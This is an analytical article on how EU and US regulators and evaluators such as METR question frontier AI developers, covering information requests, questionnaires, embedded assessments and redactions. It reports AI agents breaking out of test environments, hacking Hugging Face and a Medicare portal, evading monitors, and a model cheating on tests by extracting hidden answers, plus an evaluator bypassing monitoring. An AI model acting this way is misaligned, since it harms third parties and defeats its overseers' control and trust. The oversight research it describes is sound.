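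The AI Act also allows voluntary requests, but according to Mondaq only for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as products a developer builds on its own model. The rules for the underlying models contain no such option, and on the text of the Act a simple request to a model developer is binding. Under Article 91, the developer "shall supply the information requested", and under Article 101 it can be fined for failing to comply. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen also said before the powers took effect that requests would "become mandatory", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

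Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer the first, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores both. Article 91 does not require a second request, but sending one could protect the Commission against a developer that claimed the title of Article 91 had led it to think an answer was optional. That would be a weak defence given the words "shall supply", but a court might accept it as a reason for a smaller fine.

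Nobody needed to settle the point after the first safety requests, because Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had replied.

### Access to the model itself

If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Commission can examine its model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets detailed rules for these examinations and for proceedings that may end in a fine.

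The Commission can demand any level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and more. It can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and access to the computers that host it. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's state during an interaction. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can specify a minimum speed and capacity. Without these rules, a developer could formally comply while providing a connection too slow to run thousands of tests.

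The Commission can also require the developer to disable logging of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the evaluators' prompts would learn what they suspected and could prepare an explanation, like a suspect whose interviewer reveals the evidence at the start. But without logs, the developer would have less evidence to dispute a faulty test, and the Commission would need a way to confirm that the logging had stopped.

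The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with a developer, any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and whether it has appointed the expert before. Under the regulation, a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as very thin, so a strict ban on experts with recent contracts might exclude many of the people who know how to test these models. However, an expert who hopes for more work from developers may hesitate to embarrass one.

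The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or directly from its scientific panel. The developer can object, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. This standard makes it hard for a developer to remove a critic.

The regulation gives the evaluators access to models but not to people. Mondaq explains that the AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates the AI systems under its exclusive supervision. Articles 91 to 93 contain no similar power for general-purpose models, so the Office can send a developer written questions but has no right under these articles to question the engineer who ran a test. It might be able to question some of the same staff by investigating a chatbot that the developer built on the model.

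The Commission can also reopen proceedings that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, just as a merging company can lose a clearance it obtained with false information. But the regulation also limits how long the Commission has to impose fines, so a developer's false answer could go unpunished if it came to light too late.

### The first requests, August to December 2026

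Sources disagree about when the Commission first used its powers. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests that week.

The European Commission sent two sets of information requests. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers would stop humans or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with safety recommendations from outside. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

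The second set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model. The Commission wrote to companies that had not published one or had not answered its informal questions.

In October Virkkunen told Reuters that she was assessing the replies. Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell'UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*, which relays the interview, reports that the 30 or more companies received questions about safety and security. But Euractiv and Mondaq both link that number to copyright, so the Commission probably sent its safety questions to fewer developers.

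As Virkkunen described them, the safety questions were mostly about what arrangements were in place. A developer can describe how it monitors a model accurately and in detail without revealing whether the monitoring works. The Commission can still compare such answers with what emerges after an incident.

The AI Office has limited staff for this work. In June about 40 of its 140 employees were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. It can also draw on the scientific panel, whose members are mostly academics. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

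Two of those incidents, both over the summer, led to more requests. In one, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The other involved an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three organisations without permission. According to a Euronews report that Constantin relays, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

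On 6 November the office sent both companies more specific questions, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices.

These questions are harder to answer with reassurance because they call for numbers and specific changes. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, so a developer could also give a wrong number in good faith.

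Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and other press reports called this an investigation in October. But in November Virkkunen told reporters that the first actions were always information requests and that opening investigations was also possible, which suggests that the Commission had not yet begun formal proceedings.

On 2 December the Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta information requests about apps that create fake nude images. It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so they are not a further use of Article 91.

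### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to them.

Some legal experts argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. They can point to Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. On this view, if an unreleased model escapes from a test, the escape may be a crime or a breach of contract, but the AI Office has no authority over it.

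A Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official said a model had done both in the Hugging Face case. Virkkunen went further in her Reuters interview, saying that the Act covers these models' whole life cycle.

The official's distinction makes practical sense. The exemption lets developers experiment without regulatory paperwork, and an agent that attacks another company is no longer part of a contained experiment. The distinction is harder to find in the Act's wording, because a developer puts a model on the market by supplying it to others, and an escaped agent has not been supplied to anyone.

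Kwon and Casper (2026) give the Commission another argument in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the developer's "own use". Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles), a model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system in service. A company that uses an unreleased model to write its software may therefore already have duties under the Act. Kwon and Casper think a separate exemption for scientific research should not cover such use if the aim is to develop commercial products.

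This argument is stronger for models that employees use in their jobs than for models under evaluation, because testing a model may not count as using it. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model in the incident was already on sale, because its developer could hardly claim that the test came before release.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. It commits them to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life and reporting serious incidents. But Kwon and Casper note that the code applies only to models that the Act already covers. The Commission asked which models had caused the incidents, and the answer could therefore help determine whether it had the power to ask about them.

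### What US developers have to disclose

US rules rely less on regulators asking questions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to submit certain information without being asked.

Both laws expressly cover models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper discuss other differences between the two laws.

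| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Required, with renewal every two years |
| Protection for employees who report risks | Yes, for those responsible for handling critical safety incidents | None |
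| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban covers public statements as well as answers to officials, so the state can act against a misleading statement even if no official has asked about the subject. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects much the same honest mistakes as the EU's requirement of intent or negligence. A large developer can also face a penalty for failing to send a required document or report an incident.

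California's penalties are much smaller than the EU's. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, an EU fine of 3% would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. California could seek a separate penalty for each violation, but it would need hundreds to reach a similar total.

California and New York also receive less evidence. Developers send them summaries instead of test results, and neither state's law gives officials a technical way to check the summaries, as Kwon and Casper point out. An official who receives a reassuring summary is in much the same position as a drug reviewer who has the company's percentages but no patient records. Neither law defines how "extensively" a company must use a model internally before certain duties apply.

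The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, works under an older and broader law that lets it act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. It can demand documents and written answers, and can go to court if a company refuses. A person who knowingly gives a federal agency a false answer on a material point can be prosecuted, as happened after Davis-Besse. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide probe that included OpenAI and Anthropic.

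The FTC's authority does not depend on whether a model counts as released, so it avoids the dispute the European Commission faces. But its power over deception concerns what a company leads its customers to believe. A developer that has told customers nothing about its internal tests may not have deceived anyone, and the FTC would then need to show that the developer's conduct was unfair. The agency also generally cannot impose a fine for a first violation of the ban on deceptive practices.

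### Needing the answer before asking the question

Suppose a company trains a very capable model and uses it only to write its own software. The model has no customers who could complain about it, and outside researchers have no product to test. The law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so a regulator asks the company how much it used. The company replies that the law doesn't apply to it and that it need not answer. The regulator would need that figure to prove that the law does apply.

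Kwon and Casper argue that laws on frontier AI create a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority, then demands information, assesses compliance and enforces the rules. For internal models, that authority depends on facts such as the computing power used, the model's capabilities and how the company uses the model. The regulator may be unable to demand these facts until it has established its authority.

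A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of advanced models to hand over code, training data and weights on request. It would also ban them from releasing a model that had not gone through the bill's evaluation programme. But a regulator cannot send a request to a company it does not know about, and the ban would not affect a company that never released its model. A company in both positions could break the law for years unless an employee reported it.

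In the example, the regulator lacks both legal power and knowledge. The bill would give it the power to ask questions, but it would still struggle to know whom to ask and about what.

A legislature can solve the legal problem by allowing a regulator to investigate whether the law applies. US courts have accepted such investigations since the 1940s. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to hand over records until the Labor Department had shown that federal wage law covered their businesses. The Supreme Court ruled that the department could demand the records to find out whether it did.

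Article 91 is less explicit. It allows the Commission to request information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", and the Commission could argue that it cannot assess compliance without finding out which duties apply. A developer could reply that it has no duties to comply with. That argument is weaker if the developer already has other models on the EU market, because the Commission can then ask how it assesses and reduces the risks of those models. Some of the answers will probably cover laboratories, staff and security systems that the developer also uses for the unreleased model.

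Regulators' lack of knowledge is harder to fix. They can probably identify most frontier developers, since few companies can afford to train such models, but they may not know which models those companies use internally. New York's registration rule will produce a list of developers but not of their internal models. The EU goes further by requiring developers to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But under the Code of Practice, a developer must submit a detailed report on a model's capabilities and risks only when it puts the model on the market. If the developer only uses the model internally, the Commission mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

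According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on others' models. These reports can help the office decide what to ask developers. Companies that build on a released model may notice that it does not match its documentation, but they know little about models they have never used. For information about internal models, the office depends mostly on employees, who have to recognise a problem and accept the career risk of reporting it.

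## Questionnaires and on-site review by outside AI evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was already asking AI developers detailed written questions a year before the European Commission sent its first information requests. METR cannot compel a company to answer or fine it for a false answer. Companies cooperate voluntarily, and some have kept a say over what METR publishes.

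### The checklist for GPT-5

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, it sent the company a questionnaire called an "assurance checklist", which listed factual claims about the model and its development for OpenAI to confirm or deny. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

METR needed the answers because a model can do badly on a test for several reasons. It may be weak, its training may have taught it to hide what it can do, or the developer's staff may know a technique that makes it perform much better. METR used AI software to search GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, but only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model. METR later explained that it relied on OpenAI's assertions about the capabilities the company expected, the pressures in training,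 how to get the best performance, and what the model had the means to do.

The public report on GPT-5 omits the checklist's exact wording. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, said in an online discussion that METR had also redacted some longer excerpts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, but outsiders cannot check this without the missing text.

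METR summarized OpenAI's answers more fully in November 2025, when it evaluated a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table pairs some of these answers with examples of internal evidence that could prove them wrong.

| What OpenAI asserted | Evidence that could contradict it |
|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | Training records and tests of earlier versions |
| It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The rules for scoring the model during training |
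| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | OpenAI's own test results |
| It had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | Researchers' notes and internal software |
| It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | Records of which models its staff used |
| It did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight | Permissions and activity logs |

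METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and assumed they were true. It had little time to verify them. It sent the questions on 5 November, received answers to the most critical ones on the 10th, and shared a draft report with OpenAI on the 14th. In between, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the tests and that METR should ideally run them again.

Some of the answers would be hard to disprove even with more time. A company can truthfully say it knows of no contrary evidence if the people answering have not heard of any, even if a colleague on another team has found some. Asking for a full list of tests would work better here too.

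### Follow-up questions at Anthropic

METR was able to question Anthropic more closely. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to review a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model might take on its own initiative. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the evaluators asked the company to complete a similar checklist, then followed up on some of its answers in writing and in interviews with key employees.

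METR asked Anthropic, for example, how it had checked the accuracy of its monitors, how far training might have affected the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. In one case, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about how its training methods might make that reasoning harder to monitor. Follow-up questions can sometimes correct an honest mistake in this way, if they lead the company to check with the people who know the answer.

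METR also read an unredacted draft of a critical review by Anthropic's own staff. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones. The difference is only a rough measure of what the questioning achieved, because some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic had also resolved others that METR raised in conversation. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought some of the reasoning was overconfident. It published the checklist without Anthropic's answers.

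In 2026, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for a review of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and showed the evaluators five passages it had redacted from the public version, according to METR (2026). In May, METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review of part of another Anthropic risk report and explained how they differed. Outsiders can compare the two versions to see how METR's view changed during the exchange, which a single final report would not show.

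### Four companies, one questionnaire

A review of one model at its release can miss what the developer does with other models internally. METR (2025) therefore planned to assess whole companies periodically, using information requested from them as well as its own tests. The first result was the pilot Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), all four answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, internal use and monitoring.

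METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

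These findings combine things METR tested with things the companies told it:

| Question | What METR tested or observed | What it took from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| What could internal agents do? | Results on six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks | How staff used agents internally |
| Would agents attempt harmful actions? | Cheating during METR's own tests | Incidents reported privately, and information about training |
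| Would safeguards stop them? | How well models performed without written reasoning, and a test of Anthropic's monitoring | Descriptions of monitoring, and statements that the companies had not intentionally trained AI reasoning to look legible |

METR had to take more on trust in the companies' answers about safeguards than in their other answers. Reading a model's reasoning is a good way to catch misbehavior only if training has not made that reasoning look more open than it is. METR ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be, but it relied on the companies' statements about what they had intended in training. It tested monitoring from the inside only at Anthropic.

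METR also gave weight to the fact that it knew of no agent that had, outside artificial scenarios, taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. That is reassuring if the companies would have noticed and reported such an incident. METR could not have distinguished a company that had missed an incident, or kept it quiet, from a company that had none.

In June 2026 OpenAI updated its answers to the questionnaire's key claims for METR's evaluation of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. In its summary, METR does not say whether it checked the updates, though it could compare them with the model's unedited reasoning and OpenAI's reports of internal incidents. The model cheated so often in METR's tests that METR could not measure its abilities reliably. METR therefore depended more on OpenAI, relying partly on benchmark scores the company supplied.

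In June, METR found it encouraging that OpenAI's monitoring had caught bad behaviour and that OpenAI had reported it. The following month, OpenAI models evaded the company's internal monitoring and broke into Hugging Face's systems. What OpenAI said in June could still have been true, since monitoring can catch many incidents and miss a serious one. METR had written that only deep access to internal systems could show whether models were merely getting better at evading the monitors.

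### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. In March 2026, METR carried out the first such assessment at a frontier AI developer, Anthropic. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents for severe misbehaviour.

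The evaluator, playing a misbehaving AI, got past the existing monitors with modest effort and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours. But METR judged that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors, because monitors that also covered the evaluator's notes and brainstorming would have caught the evaluator almost immediately.

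A questionnaire would probably have missed these weaknesses. Anthropic could have sincerely answered that it knew of none, and METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. On-site testing is therefore most valuable when the developer is honestly mistaken, because that is when written questions work worst.

In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, carried out an investigation at OpenAI into how the agents had behaved during the Hugging Face intrusion. They planned two days on site but spent six, after OpenAI agreed to two further visits so that they could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. They also asked for a more comprehensive set of transcripts because the information OpenAI first provided had limitations.

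The evaluators found that one of the agents' main motivations was to understand how the test's scoring program worked. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, so this finding rests mostly on records that OpenAI selected and supplied, though the evaluators could challenge the selection. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

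The Anthropic review covered monitoring, the OpenAI review began after the damage had occurred, and neither tested whether a developer can keep its agents contained. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has tested this, although containment failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta let models reach outside systems in 2026.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much of it depends on the company's unverified claims, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. As the level rises, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of the company, rather than drawing conclusions mainly about one system.

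Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best practice as of January 2026 and a starting point for all frontier AI. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally out of reach for now. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4.

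By this measure, no existing audit can establish that a frontier developer has not misled its auditors about anything important. The Anthropic assessment had some features of level 2, since the evaluator tested the software instead of accepting a description of it. But one person examined only part of one system, which falls well short of the company-wide view that level 2 requires.

Auditors should have more access when an audit is meant to provide more assurance. Brundage and colleagues list access to model internals, training processes, computing power allocation, governance records and staff interviews. Auditors could inspect the most sensitive material on site, or have AI software summarise information that the company will not show them directly. Such summaries would protect secrets, but auditors would have to trust both the software and the company's choice of what to give it.

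Audit findings can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when one of them no longer holds. A company's answers to a questionnaire could lapse in the same way. The answer "We do not use this model for safety work" may stop being true a month after the company gives it, and an evaluator who has the answer only in writing may never learn of the change.

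### How to design an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues set out seven choices that developers and evaluators should settle before an assessment begins.

| Choice | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What to examine | At least the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment |
| How to gather information | Use systems, staff and documents, with the access of employees who do similar work |
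| How long to stay | Continuously |
| When to investigate further | After serious incidents or material changes |
| What terms to agree | Access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What to publish | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where to take serious concerns | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

The recommendation that evaluators stay continuously would change current practice the most. Evaluators often learn what to ask only after they have started, which makes a fixed period a problem, as the extra visits to OpenAI show. A developer that decides when to invite them can also choose a time when it expects a good result. An agreement to investigate after certain events relies on the developer to report them, since outsiders cannot see many of them.

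US regulators keep inspectors on site in other industries, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant. Placing two evaluators at each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would occupy eight people full-time, which is a lot for a field with few qualified organisations. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews as an interim measure, but do not consider them equivalent to keeping evaluators on site.

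Evaluators who stay for months may also come to see problems the way the company does. Rotating them would help, but each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems. If there are too few evaluators to rotate, Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the findings.

A developer can let on-site evaluators interview its engineers. The European Commission has no express power to conduct such interviews when it examines a general-purpose model. The evaluators can compare what the engineers say with the developer's formal account and with the logs. But employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, and a developer that granted access voluntarily can decline to renew it.

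### Secrets, legal exposure and cost

Developers worry that evaluators working in their offices could learn trade secrets by overhearing a conversation or seeing a system unrelated to the review. Charnock and colleagues propose company laptops, limited permissions, supervision and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They argue that, with strong restrictions, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately. The comparison is fair for one person, but each evaluator adds to the number of people who know the secrets, and some evaluators visit several competing companies.

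The legal worry, that an evaluator's notes may become evidence in a lawsuit, is harder to answer. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites scrutiny could therefore create evidence against itself, which a competitor could avoid by refusing scrutiny. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the developer of a legal demand and to seek confidential treatment, but they cannot override a court. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never uncover anything damaging would provide no assurance.

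That is a good reason for the public to want these assessments, but it gives companies less reason to volunteer for them. Requiring all frontier developers to undergo them by law would remove the advantage of refusing. It would also let evaluators report unresolved dangers to a government body without fearing that the company would end the arrangement.

Cost is the least persuasive objection to a short review. Hosting one evaluator for three weeks takes some time from engineers, lawyers and security staff, but OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". An assessment that prevented one such incident could save enough to cover many visits. However, nobody has shown that evaluators would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and keeping evaluators permanently at every developer would cost much more than the pilots.

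Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, but they do not quantify either. Two short assessments provide good evidence that such reviews are feasible and can find real faults, but very little evidence of how many faults they miss. The case for these reviews also comes from a fairly small group of people. Four of the paper's eight authors contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did three METR employees.

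### Who controls the published report

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

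Letting companies approve evaluators' reports before publication can mislead readers even if the companies change nothing in them. Suppose an evaluator completes ten reviews, two of which find serious problems, and the developers block those two reports. The public sees eight reports, all favourable. As with unravelling, readers can infer something from a missing report only if they know there is a result to disclose. If the evaluator could at least announce that it had completed ten reviews, readers would know that two reports were missing and could ask why.

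Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise in which a developer may block the findings but must let the evaluator disclose the purpose and dates of the review. Blocking a whole report would be hard to explain, because narrow redactions could protect most secrets. It would not prove that the evaluator found a danger, however, since the developer might still be protecting a secret. Charnock and colleagues themselves recommend a stricter arrangement, in which evaluators keep editorial control and developers cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

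Redaction terms have varied between reviews. Anthropic marked each redaction in its 2025 sabotage report and asked METR to say publicly whether the redactions were justified. METR found that, on balance, they were, and identified the only ones that mattered to its assessment. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report let METR publish without their approval, though METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. Marking each redaction serves readers best, because they can see where evidence is missing and an independent person has read what was removed.

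Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a less obvious problem. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so a developer cannot reward a favorable report with a larger fee. But METR has accepted model access and free usage from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. It uses this access for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Standard terms would also help unpaid evaluators, who now have to negotiate access with each company separately.

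### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to other parties, but it could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not make the same commitment.

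Amodei's terms would fix several weaknesses of the pilots. A permanent team could follow up after the first answer. A developer could no longer suppress a conclusion by calling it confidential, as long as someone else decides what counts as commercially sensitive. Altman's promise of employee-like access would address the main limit on the Hugging Face investigation if it included the models and infrastructure data that the evaluators could not reach.

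A public promise does not give an evaluator the right to enter a building or publish a report. That requires a signed agreement that names the evaluator, defines its access and specifies who settles disputes over redactions. METR lists a second risk assessment exercise from August to October 2026 and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, in partnership with Anthropic, in September. The exercise began before the promises, and a company can support an evaluation without hosting a permanent team, so neither is enough to show that a developer has kept its promise. Better evidence would be a series of public reports in which the evaluators state what access they requested, what the developer refused, and whether the refusals affected their conclusions.

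## Why frontier AI models are hard to check by questioning

Even an evaluator working in a developer's offices depends on someone there knowing the answer. If a regulator asks a manufacturer how many valves it tested, an engineer can look up the number. But a developer of frontier AI models may not know what its models have done, and what it does know may be uncertain or out of date by the time a regulator reads it.

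### When the developer does not know

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. According to ECO, she included companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, saying that they had had incidents too.

One incident in Australia shows how long a developer can remain unaware of what its agent has done. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

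| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
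| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |

Suppose a regulator had asked OpenAI in July whether its agents had entered any Australian government system. The company could have sincerely replied that it knew of no such case. By late August the same reply would have been false, but it would have looked no different to the regulator.

Outside evidence would probably not have helped either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts.

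OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search its old records, which cover billions of test and training runs. By October it had notified over 100 organisations of incidents and was spending more than $500,000 a day to search around 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 processors. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

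Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep and search logs of what their agents do. A developer then has to find out the answer instead of reporting only what its staff already know. This also closes the loophole in Dye's model, where outsiders cannot tell an operator with a bad result from one that never looked. The request should specify which runs to search, over what period, and what counts as an incident.

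The regulator also needs to know how many intrusions the search misses. It could have the developer add records of 100 staged intrusions to the logs, much as researchers planted errors in papers to test peer reviewers. If the search finds 80 of the staged intrusions and 60 real ones, there were probably about 75 real intrusions, so the search missed about 15. The estimate will be too low if real intrusions are harder to spot than staged ones.

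KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic told the Australian inquiry it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. Such a review is much better evidence than a statement that nobody at the company had heard of a breach, and a test with staged intrusions would show how much better.

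Developers have to keep logs before anyone knows which ones will matter. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a Canadian visa applicant who challenged a refusal but could not see the spreadsheets officers had used, because officials deleted them every day. But keeping everything reduces privacy. When a US court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to retain its users' chats, including ones they had deleted, the company appealed on privacy grounds. That objection is weaker for the logs of a developer's internal agents, which should contain fewer conversations with people outside the company.

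Real-time monitoring can shorten the delay. Kwon said an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it was not meant to, which let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. But an alarm responds only to behaviour its designers anticipated, so developers would still need to search their logs.

### When nobody agrees on the measurement

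A developer may know exactly what happened in its tests and still have no single right answer to give. METR's time horizon is a common measure of what AI models can do. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mainly on how METR scored cheating.

| How METR scored attempts in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval or caveat |
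|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably |

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade its work.

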